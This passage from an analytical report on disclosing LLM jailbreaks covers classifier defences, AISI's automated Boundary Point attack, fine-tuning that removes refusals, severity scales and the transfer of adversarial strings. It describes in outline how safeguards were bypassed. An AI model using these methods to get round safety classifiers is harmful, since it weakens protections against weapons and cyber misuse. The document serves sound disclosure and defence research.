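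Anthropic next invited the public to attack a version of the classifiers. People spent about 3,700 hours on it over seven days, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. Four participants extracted answers to all eight target questions, and one of them had a fully universal jailbreak.

By January 2026 Anthropic had redesigned the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two families of attack that got past the older design. In one, the attacker scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless material. In the other, the model disguised its answer, so a classifier that read only the answer missed the harm. Anthropic's main remedy was a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It then reduced the computation needed by having a very lightweight check screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a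 better check.

The table compares the four designs. A vulnerability is high-risk if an attack using it gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
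| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Reads answer with question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in refusals matters when deciding whether a fix is practical. If a service handled 10 million requests a day, refusing 0.38% of them would block 38,000, while refusing 0.05% would block 5,000. A developer that can tighten its safeguards with so few refusals has less reason to ignore a report of a flaw.

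The improvement in security is less certain. If the final system had been as weak as the older design, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The result also depends on who tests the system. Nobody in Anthropic's reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, but expert red-teamers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

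Even an attack that gets through may leave the attacker with worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, which it normally answered correctly 74.2% of the time. When they asked the questions through two of the disguised attacks, accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. A fix that forces attackers to use such disguises therefore reduces the harm even if it doesn't keep them out. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

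Anthropic took about a year to get from its first published design (Sharma and colleagues, January 2025) to this one, and the last stage included a month of trials on live traffic. A researcher who sets a 90-day deadline can reasonably expect a developer to block a family of prompts by then, but not to redesign its defences.

### More effort, but always a way in

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023 and found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it examined. It also found that the strongest safeguards take much more work to break. The expert effort needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. This is the increase from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies described.

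The comparison covers only two models, and Davies's team broke the first in ten minutes mostly because the developer hadn't blocked an attack that was already public. Some of the 40-fold gain could have come from blocking that attack. Seven hours is also a short time for someone planning a serious crime, although an ordinary criminal would need far longer than Davies's specialists and might not succeed at all.

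Davies attributes the progress to deliberate spending on safeguards rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In a competition his institute ran with the security company Grey Swan AI, models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack, according to the summary of Davies's talk. His team took between about 30 minutes and about five hours to break the newest models from different companies.

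A researcher should therefore consider the particular developer and subject. A company that has built classifiers for biological weapons can use a new example to improve them. If it has built nothing comparable for fraud or harassment, it may respond to a report about those only by blocking the reported string. Davies also said that whenever defenders had made progress, his team had found more sophisticated attacks, and he expected this to continue.

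### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

In February 2026 AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a search method it had developed to break the strongest of these safeguards. The method automatically alters an attack and keeps the changes that help. Its only feedback is whether the classifier blocked each attempt.

AISI's researchers tried it in November 2025 on the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, using hard questions about biological misuse. They scored each answer by how many specific technical details it contained. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* gives these results:

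| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average with basic prompting for fuller answers | 68% | Not given |
| Best of 50 attempts at each question | 39.9%, or 80.4% with the extra prompting | 94.3% |
| Requests needed to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
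| Cost of those requests | $330 | $210 |

The averages exclude attempts that produced no answer. The jailbreaks were universal, since an attack developed on a few questions also worked on questions that weren't used to develop it. Anthropic confirmed that this was the first fully automated attack it knew of to succeed against its classifiers without inside information, and that the result would have met its reward programme's bar for a universal jailbreak.

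The $330 understates what the attack would cost a criminal because it leaves out months of research. The researchers also needed a human-devised jailbreak to overcome the model's own refusals, though they describe such jailbreaks as much easier to develop. Above all, they used accounts the companies had agreed not to ban. An ordinary customer whose requests the system kept flagging would probably lose the account long before the search finished. Someone who divided the work among 1,000 accounts would still send 660 requests from each. Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled people with smaller budgets, and the experiment doesn't show that such people could now get through.

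AISI does not think a company can simply patch this attack, because it relies on general properties of classifiers. Better training may slow it without stopping it. AISI therefore recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns in large batches of traffic, where hundreds of thousands of related requests should stand out. It also recommends several layers of defence, so that an attacker who beats one does not beat the whole system.

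Both companies developed defences specifically against the attack during the embargo of at least six weeks, and they were still working with AISI on more when the details came out.

AISI published the central idea, an outline of the procedure and the results. It withheld the code, the attack strings, the human-made jailbreak, the extra prompting, and several techniques that made the search faster and more stable. The researchers checked that these omissions mattered by watching experienced engineers try to rebuild the method from the public paper. A researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce the attack even with AISI's help. Few people who publish attacks test their omissions this way, and more should.

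The researchers gave three reasons for publishing. People who build classifiers for other purposes need to know that this type of attack exists. Sophisticated attackers are probably exploring something similar, because the central idea is a natural one. The work also points to a specific defence, monitoring traffic in batches.

The last reason seems the strongest. A company can adopt batch monitoring without knowing any of the withheld details, and an attacker who has read about it still has to send a great many requests. The claim about sophisticated attackers is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. Several weeks of work, with help, is a serious obstacle for most criminals but a minor one for a state. Because nobody can patch the flaw, waiting longer for a complete fix would have achieved little, but the published idea will also remain useful to attackers for longer than a description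 of a repaired flaw would.

### Google's reason for not paying for jailbreaks

Google offers rewards of up to $30,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that the programme excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections. Google said it cares deeply about these problems but doesn't think a reward programme is the right way to deal with them, and it asks people to report them through its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's reason, that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and disagree with it because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as Peng and colleagues reported.

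The two sides seem to be describing flaws at different levels. Google is right that nobody knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak, and AISI's record supports this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that a developer can often make one family of prompts much less effective without solving the larger problem. But their claim that companies can usually implement a fix is too optimistic if the fix must also withstand attackers who adapt to it, since Nasr and colleagues found that defences usually fail against such attackers.

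Even so, Google's reason doesn't justify the lack of a proper channel for reports. Boundary Point Jailbreaking is about as hard to patch as any known attack, yet Anthropic and OpenAI both used a private report of it to build new defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product reporting and found that users can mark an answer as unsafe but can't describe the method that produced it. Such a report could help Google block one prompt, but it does little to help staff block others that use the same method.

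### Copies that nobody can recall

Most of the fixes described so far run on the developer's computers. The classifier checks each request, the monitoring system reads the developer's records, and a banned user loses access to the developer's service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on a private machine, where none of these protections exist unless that person installs them. Only the refusal training comes with the parameters, and the user can train it away.

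*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning can produce a model that gives detailed, high-quality answers to harmful requests, whereas earlier methods often made the answers worse. Newer models appeared to be more vulnerable than older ones. Murphy and colleagues conclude that anyone who releases a model that users can fine-tune should assume they are also releasing its "evil twin", which is equally capable and will do whatever a criminal asks.

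The method also worked through paid services that let customers fine-tune company-hosted models, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A company that hosts its model can still respond by screening customers' training data, testing each customized model before allowing its use, or closing the service. The developer of an open-weight model can only release a better version and hope that people switch. Law-abiding users may switch, but someone who wants the old version for its weakness will keep it.

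A business that offers an open-weight model to its customers can still add classifiers and ban accounts, so privately reporting a flaw to such businesses may protect many people. The report does nothing about copies on private machines. For those copies, a researcher should count no benefit from a fix and base her decision on what attackers would gain. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models were already 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

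### Signs that a fix covers only the reported example

A developer may honestly tell a researcher that it has fixed her jailbreak when it has blocked only the prompt she sent. She should first look at how the company tested the fix. Retesting her original prompt and finding that it fails shows very little. The company should also have tested versions it didn't use in training, preferably written by people who knew about the fix and were trying to beat it. A near-zero success rate for a public collection of old jailbreaks is also weak evidence, since many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had similar scores.

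She can learn something about the fix from the questions the company asked her. Engineers who want to block a whole family of similar prompts will usually want to know why hers works, which subjects it covers and which variations she tried. If the company asked only for a copy of the harmful answer, it probably didn't have enough information to do more than block her prompt.

The fix may also have blocked only the format of the attack. Suppose the jailbreak was a harmful request written as a recipe. If the chatbot now refuses to write harmless recipes but still answers the harmful request when it is written as a letter, the developer has trained its classifier to detect recipes instead of the harmful request. Conversely, the fix may work for only one subject. A prompt that no longer produces answers about pathogens may still produce them about malware, especially if the company's strongest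 classifiers cover only biology.

A fix that arrives within an hour is probably a text filter, but speed isn't a reliable sign, because a company that already has a good process for generating examples may also be able to act quickly. A filter can be a sensible first step while engineers work on a better fix. The researcher can ask whether that work is under way and when the company expects to finish it.

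If the company permits it, she should test the fix herself, with requests that would reveal a failure without producing anything dangerous. She also needs enough attempts. If she tries 20 new variations of the attack and all of them are blocked, the attack could still work up to about 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. To be equally sure that it works less than 1% of the time, she would need about 300 blocked attempts in a row, and even then the result would cover only the kinds of variation she had thought to try.

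## Judging what attackers gain that they did not already have

Someone who commits a crime with a jailbreak from a published paper might have been able to commit it without the paper. An attacker's counterfactual gain from a paper is only what they could not have done otherwise. This gain can be small for three reasons. Attackers may already have the technique or be about to find it. They may be unable to use it in the form the researcher released. Or the jailbroken model may give them nothing that other tools don't.

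Any one of these can bring the gain close to zero, so a researcher should begin with whichever she can check most cheaply.

### Would attackers have had the technique anyway?

Hobbyists were sharing jailbreaks before most academics took an interest. For *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They found 1,405 jailbreaks and 131 communities that shared them. Twenty-eight accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Five prompts worked about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

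Developers have trained their models to resist role-play jailbreaks, but people still write them. A researcher who finds a clever one should assume that some hobbyist already has it or soon will.

FAR.AI's test of known jailbreaks, which drew on more than 60 public techniques, gives a more current picture of what attackers can find without new ideas. Its staff counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gives these results:

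| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 combinations guided by experts | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

About one random combination in 16 broke Grok 4.5, so a paper that adds another such jailbreak for that model gives attackers very little. A universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would give them more, because known techniques don't readily produce one. The dollar figures probably don't include the work of building the toolkit, which a criminal would have to rebuild or do without.

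Threat reports show that criminals and spies have mostly used simple methods. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a handful of people who pasted public jailbreaks into its Gemini chatbot, followed by a request for malicious code. Gemini refused. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. The group split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model that it worked for a security firm doing defensive tests, tactics that nobody needs a research paper to think of.

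Attackers also learn from each other, and some sell what they know. The security company Cato Networks reported in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (2025) that criminals were selling access to chatbots that were actually existing models instructed to ignore their safeguards. One skilled person can therefore serve many customers who would never read a paper. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the Boko Haram training and the Russian cybercriminals mentioned earlier, which suggests that the knowledge has also reached armed groups and organised crime.

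This evidence has a bias that is hard to correct. Companies write threat reports about the attackers they caught, and clumsy attackers are easier to catch. A group that used an advanced technique and kept its accounts would not appear in these reports. So the reports show that simple jailbreaks circulate widely, but they are weak evidence that sophisticated ones don't.

A researcher can check whether attackers already have her technique or would find it themselves, which tells her more than general reports do. She can search the forums where people trade jailbreaks, preferably in more than one language. She can also ask a colleague who knows the field but not her result to attack the same model for a week. If the colleague finds the technique, strangers probably will too. Once she reports the attack privately, the developer can search its past traffic for the same pattern. This is the most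 conclusive check, since it can show whether somebody has already used the attack. She should ask for the result, though the developer may not share it.

### Can attackers use it as published?

Criminals have made less use of academic attacks than academics tend to fear. Much of the academic literature relies on calculating or estimating gradients, which show how to change an input, pixel by pixel or word by word, to fool a model most efficiently. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a 2022 position paper, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and industry concluded from three case studies of real systems that actual attackers prefer simple tactics. For example, people running fake login pages got past an automated detector with simple changes to images, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

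There are two possible explanations for this. Perhaps attackers can't use academic methods, because the papers are hard to follow and assume access that outsiders don't have. Or perhaps they could, but don't need to while simple tricks like blurring a logo still work. The record is somewhat reassuring for researchers if the first explanation is right, but it is a poor guide to the future if the second is, because attackers will look for better methods once the easy ones stop working.

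The second explanation probably matters more now. When developers leave well-known techniques unblocked, as two of the four in FAR.AI's test had, attackers have no reason to study new ones. When a developer has blocked them all, an attacker who won't switch to another model must invent a new technique or find one, and research papers are an obvious place to look. Serious attackers are therefore more likely to read a paper about a well-defended model than the history suggests.

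AI assistants also reduce the skill a reader needs to use a published method. In the past, the reader had to understand the paper and write the code. An assistant can now do much of both, and as described earlier, AI agents turned public records of software flaws into working exploits for a few dollars each. This extends what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone to less skilled people who could not have followed the paper alone. Some methods are still hard to reproduce. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking even with help, though a later assistant may well shorten that.

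Before publishing, a researcher can test whether withholding parts of her paper would hinder attackers by giving the rest to a capable AI assistant and asking it to rebuild the attack. If it succeeds in an afternoon, withholding those parts would protect nobody. If it fails, she should try again with hints that an experienced reader could supply. Hosted assistants may refuse the task, which could make the paper look safer than it is, so she also needs to try an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Running that model on her own machine avoids sending an unpublished attack to another company.

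Besides skill, an attack may require thousands of accounts, access that the company gives only to trusted testers, or a feature that ordinary customers never see, such as the detector's confidence score. A paper should state these requirements plainly. Researchers sometimes play them down because an attack that needs special access seems less impressive, and readers then can't tell whether the danger is real.

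### Does the jailbroken model help them?

If one model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can try another. The gain from a jailbreak is therefore how much more the jailbroken model can do than the attacker's best alternative, which is usually the strongest freely available model. Attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so anything it can do doesn't count as a gain. The comparison should also include search engines, textbooks, ordinary hacking tools and services sold on criminal markets.

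The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The size of that lag affects how much a jailbreak of a closed model can add to what attackers already have. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average, based on its combined index of benchmarks. In 2024 it found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. New models appear monthly, so a researcher needs a current estimate for her own subject. The gap may be much wider in dangerous biology than in programming, for example, if a developer removes dangerous biology from its training data before releasing an open-weight model.

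Weakly guarded commercial models also add to what attackers can already do. If an attacker can get a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for $58, a new jailbreak of a stronger model gives them only the capabilities Grok lacks. Weaker models turned out to match the results of a disputed 2026 jailbreak of Fable 5.

Researchers can measure the gain by giving the same tasks to the jailbroken model, the best open-weight model without refusals, and a person with ordinary tools. They should test the jailbroken model using the jailbreak itself, because disguising requests often makes answers worse. Suppose a closed model completes 70% of the tasks without safeguards but only 50% through the jailbreak. If the open-weight model completes 45%, the jailbreak adds 5 percentage points over the open-weight model, not the 25 suggested by testing the closed model without safeguards.

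The tasks used to measure what attackers gain from AI have to resemble the ones that hold them back. Google DeepMind's Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argued in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that evaluations of AI's help to hackers were ad hoc and ignored the separate phases of an attack. They sorted more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks into seven typical sequences and looked for the stages that cost attackers most. A jailbreak that produces a convincing fraudulent email, for instance, saves a criminal little because writing one was already cheap, but a jailbreak that removes the need to hire an expert for the hardest stage could make an attack possible for the first time.

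An attacker may also gain speed without gaining any new ability. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the group relied mostly on security testing tools that anyone could download, but Anthropic estimated that its model did 80% to 90% of the work, which let a few people pursue many targets at once. Testing only whether the model could do something new would have put this gain near zero. Measuring the hours of skilled labour saved would have been more accurate.

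These estimates are easiest to combine as lengths of time. Let D be the number of months before attackers would have found the technique themselves, F the number before the developer fixes the flaw, and L the number before a freely available model can do the same work. If the technique is usable as published, attackers benefit from now until either F or L arrives. Without publication they would have started only after D. The publication therefore gives them an extra period equal to the smallest of the three:

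extra months = min(D, F, L)

Suppose attackers would take 12 months to find a technique, the developer needs 3 months to fix the flaw, and free models will match the developer's model in 6 months. Publishing now gives attackers 3 extra months to use the technique, or 6 if the fix fails, until free models catch up. If a hobbyist would have posted the same technique next month, publishing now gives attackers 1 extra month, whether or not the fix works.

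The formula uses the same F whether or not the attack is published, though publicity may make the developer act faster. It also counts every month equally. A fraudster earns something every day that a jailbreak works, so an extra month does about a month's damage. But someone who needs one good answer about a pathogen can get it in an afternoon, so extra months hardly matter in that case.

### Two scales for grading jailbreaks

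Two recent proposals try to turn judgements like these into a score. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, when it made Claude Fable 5 available again after a suspension. In November, the Frontier Model Forum published Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is open for comment until 21 December 2026. Both cover only cyberattacks, so a researcher with a chemistry or biology jailbreak can borrow their structure but would have to write her own descriptions of each score.

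*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, notes that Anthropic explicitly modelled its draft jailbreak framework on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of software flaws. Anthropic is writing the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies in its Glasswing programme.

Both proposals use nearly the same four measures. The table lists them beside the factors in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework. The description of the Forum's scores comes from Tom's Hardware.

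| What the measure captures | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework | Closest factor in Shevlane and Dafoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the results exceed existing tools | Capability gain. The top score, 4, means expert-level results or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Capability gain. 0 means no improvement on other tools, and 3 means roughly what the model could do without safeguards | Whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, applied to the model's answers |
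| How many kinds of attack it works for | Breadth. 0 means a single vulnerability | Capability scope. 3 means at least two unrelated kinds of attack | The severity of the possible harm |
| How easily someone can use it | Ease of weaponisation, counted from when the attacker has the technique | Ease of deployment. 0 means an expert must steer it, and 3 means a novice can run it with little effort | Whether attackers can absorb and apply the knowledge |
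| How easily someone can get it | Discoverability. A public technique gets full marks | Ease of discovery. 0 means great expense or special access, and 3 means anyone can look it up | Whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, applied to the technique |
| What defenders gain | Not scored | Not scored | Whether defenders would have had the knowledge, whether they can use it, and whether a solution exists and spreads |

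Anthropic separates two kinds of expertise that people often confuse when they discuss jailbreaks. Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, and ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak might require an expert in prompting and produce work that impresses an experienced hacker, or it might be easy to paste in and help only beginners. Anthropic also rates the capability gain lower if many of the answers are wrong, because picking out the good ones takes the expertise that the model was supposed to provide.

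Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding makes sense if each score is roughly a logarithm, because adding logarithms multiplies the quantities behind them. Doubling an attacker's ability then counts the same as doubling the number of attackers. But if the capability gain is zero, the product should be zero too, and a simple sum would still give a famous, easy, wide-ranging jailbreak points on the other three measures. Anthropic therefore stops scoring and assigns CJS-0 when the capability gain is zero. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum gets a similar result by making capability gain both a floor and a ceiling for the rating.

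Adding up the scores also hides differences between jailbreaks. On Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak with a capability gain of 4 and zeros elsewhere has the same total as one that scores 1 on every measure, even though the first is a narrow secret that could help an expert do something terrible and the second is a mild nuisance. To deal with this, Anthropic lets staff raise the level afterwards, but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already led to the discovery of a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, or if no fix is possible soon.

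Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on a great many servers. In two versions of the example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it then. In the third, the model finds it today, when every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing each time, but in the third version the capability gain and the final level are both zero.

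A severity score therefore needs a date. A researcher who held back a jailbreak last year because no other model offered the same help should repeat the comparison, since a free model may now offer it. The Forum's baseline also changes over time. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak scores zero for capability gain unless it works better than what they sell. The Forum says a flaw that scores zero may still be harmful, but that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with it.

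Comparing each attack only with the tools already available can hide a large total gain for attackers. Suppose five companies each release a model that is slightly better at hacking than the last, and somebody jailbreaks each one. Every jailbreak scores low because it adds little to the one before, even though the fifth adds a lot to the tools that existed before the first. Shevlane and Dafoe's warning about small contributions applies here. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described the choice of baseline for judging models as an open question, and the new framework has not obviously answered it. Today's tools are still the right baseline for a decision about one paper, because withholding the paper can't take those tools away. A company deciding how much to spend on safeguards, or a government deciding whether to regulate, should also consider the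 total gain over time.

A researcher can use the scales to score the same jailbreak twice, once as if she kept it secret and once as if she published it, though their designers may not have intended this use. Suppose a jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain and 2 for scope on the Forum's measures. While it is secret, it scores 1 for ease of deployment and 0 for ease of discovery, a total of 1 for likelihood. If she publishes the prompts and code, both of these might rise to 3, for a total of 6. If she publishes only the idea, discovery might rise to 1 and deployment stay at 1, for a total of 2. Capability gain and scope, which measure severity, stay the same in each case.

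Anthropic's draft is less suited to this judgment because it gives a zero for discoverability if a technique took months of specialist work "and/or" if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. A prompt that a moderately skilled person could find in a weekend might then score zero only because its reporter kept it confidential, which would understate the risk of waiting.

Neither scale measures what defenders learn, which is reasonable for a tool that helps engineers decide which jailbreak to fix first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that firms must weigh the benefits their models offer defenders, but this applies to releasing a model, not to publishing a flaw in it. Other developers may most need to hear about a jailbreak that scores high.

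The scores are also predictions that nobody has yet checked against real attacks. For software flaws, security teams can supplement a severity score with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which uses records of past attacks to estimate how likely criminals are to use a flaw in the next 30 days. No comparable public record exists for jailbreaks. According to Kumari, Microsoft prefers to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the technique used. That is sensible for past incidents, but a researcher deciding whether to publish has no consequences to judge yet.

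### Developers grading their own flaws

Either scale gives people a shared vocabulary, but the developer will usually still decide the score, and it has reasons to choose a low one. A serious jailbreak can embarrass a company, alarm its customers and bring in the government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that AI companies can already dispute how severe a reported jailbreak is and decide how long to take to fix it.

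The capability gain measure gives a company the most room to score a jailbreak low. The company can accept that the jailbreak works but point to another tool that does something similar, and its staff choose both the tool and the test. It could also point to a rival with poor safeguards, so one developer's neglect would lower the scores of everyone else's flaws. Anthropic's rule that staff may raise a level but not lower it gives little protection, because the company itself assigns the four scores that produce the provisional level.

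The Forum is not independent of the companies either. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), described it to a US congressional subcommittee as an industry-supported non-profit, so its members would be grading jailbreaks of their own products on a scale from a body they support. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates companies' safety practices, found a similar weakness in their wider safety frameworks, which sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides, but it credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits.

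A company probably knows more about the capability gain from a jailbreak than the person who reported it. The company can run its model with the safeguards off, which no outsider can do, and it can search its logs for signs that anyone has used the jailbreak. Researchers also have a reason to choose a weak baseline, just as a company may choose a strong one, because a high score brings them attention and, in a reward programme, possibly money.

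Independent testers can check part of the grade. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how well the safeguards of 54 models resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons, and it keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. In November 2026, it gave Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon a 5.7% chance of failing in a single attempt on chemical weapons, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures don't measure how much a criminal would gain from the answers, which is the part of the grade that companies can most easily distort.

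Until someone independent measures that, a researcher can protect herself by recording her own scores, the date and the tools she compared against before she contacts the company. If the company's grade is lower, she should ask which tool it used as the baseline and whether that tool completed the same tasks. A company with a good answer can give it without revealing how its safeguards work.

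## Judging how far the attack carries over to other models

Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak to one company, waits three weeks for a fix and then publishes the prompt. If it also works on four rival chatbots whose developers haven't been told, anyone who reads her paper can use it on all four that day. Researchers say an attack transfers when it is built on one model but also works on others. For an attack that transfers, the time until a fix in the earlier formula for the extra months attackers gain is the time until the last affected developer has one, so she needs some idea of how many developers are affected.

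### Why one attack can work on several models

Rival developers collect much of their training text from the same public web and teach their models to follow instructions in similar ways. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* suggests that attacks may carry over to some extent between any language models trained on similar sources.

Developers also train some models on the answers of another, usually stronger, model, a practice called distillation. Vicuna, an open-weight model that researchers often use to build attacks, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. A model trained this way may pick up the original's weaknesses as well as its style.

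Some models share an ancestor because businesses can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it for their own products. *One Leak Away* (2025) tested whether the public original could help predict which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned version. The researchers used several versions of a Llama 2 model and trained small classifiers on the original's internal calculations. For a version left out of the training, the classifiers predicted correctly about 75% of the time or more. A company that keeps its fine-tuned model private may therefore still be vulnerable to attackers who study the public one.

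Shared data, methods and ancestry may all matter because they lead models to process text alike. A model converts each prompt into long lists of numbers, called its internal representation. If two models represent prompts in similar ways, a prompt that gets past one model's refusal training may well get past the other's.

### How researchers measure transfer

To measure transfer, researchers build an attack on one or more source models, run it unchanged on a target model and count the successes. The result depends heavily on which attacks they include. Suppose they try 1,000 prompts on a source model, 100 succeed there, and 30 of those also succeed on the target. The transfer rate is 30% if they count only the prompts that worked on the source, but 3% if they count all 1,000. A researcher whose jailbreak already works on one model needs the first figure.

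Repeated tries also raise the chance of at least one success, so two studies can report very different success rates for the same attack if one allows a single try and the other allows ten.

### The claim of 2023 and the attempts to repeat it

Zou and colleagues wrote a program that added a string of text to harmful requests and kept altering the string until open-weight models complied. They built their strings using 25 harmful requests and two sizes of the open-weight model Vicuna. One run also used two sizes of Guanaco, another open-weight model. They then tried the strings on commercial models with 388 requests. The table gives the share of requests that each model made a reasonable attempt to fulfil.

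| Target | Request alone | With one string built on all four source models | With at least one of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

These results showed that someone could prepare an attack on free models and use it on products they had never examined. Such an attack can be harder to detect because the attacker does the most conspicuous work on a private machine. Monitoring could detect the huge number of requests in AISI's search against Anthropic's classifiers, but a transferred attack may need only a few.

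It is unclear from the figures why the strings transferred. Zou and colleagues noted that GPT-3.5 might have been especially vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and that a content filter may have lowered the success rate for Claude. The rates for PaLM 2 aren't comparable with the others because the researchers took eight answers to each request and counted a success if any of them complied.

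The rates can also understate the danger. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, after which nearly all of them worked. An attacker can easily do the same, so an attack that transfers imperfectly may still save a great deal of effort.

Zou and colleagues told the companies about the attack before publishing it and expected the strings printed in the paper to stop working. This makes the original result hard to check on commercial models, since a later failure could mean either that the strings never transferred well or that the companies had blocked them.

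In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) focused on 13 open-weight models because nobody could alter them during the test. They rebuilt the attack from the same combinations of source models, made three strings for each combination, and measured how much each string raised the rate of harmful answers. The average rise was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and a version of Starling. Strings built on either of two Llama 2 models, which differed in size, didn't reliably work on the other.

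Transfer depended a lot on how a developer had trained its model to refuse. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers resisted almost every string. Models trained only to imitate examples of good answers refused ordinary harmful requests, but the strings broke them easily. Zou and colleagues had mostly tested open-weight models of this weaker kind. Meade and colleagues reproduced the high rate on GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They showed that the method doesn't reliably produce transferable strings, but did not claim that no such strings exist.

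Attacks hidden in pictures transferred even less. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked more than 40 open-weight models that accept both images and text. Each altered image broke the model it was built against but had little or no effect on any other. An image built against eight models at once broke all eight but still failed on models outside the group.

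The attack did carry over between near-copies. When two models started from the same parts and differed only in how much training data they had seen, an image built on the first raised the second's score for harmful, useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first. Further training of a single model also weakened the attack. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% that the model reached without an attack. But an image built on eight close relatives of a target usually worked almost as well on the target as on those eight. An outsider rarely has eight close relatives of a commercial model, so these results are fairly reassuring about hosted systems, though less so about a family of models that a developer releases openly in many versions.

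### When transfer happens

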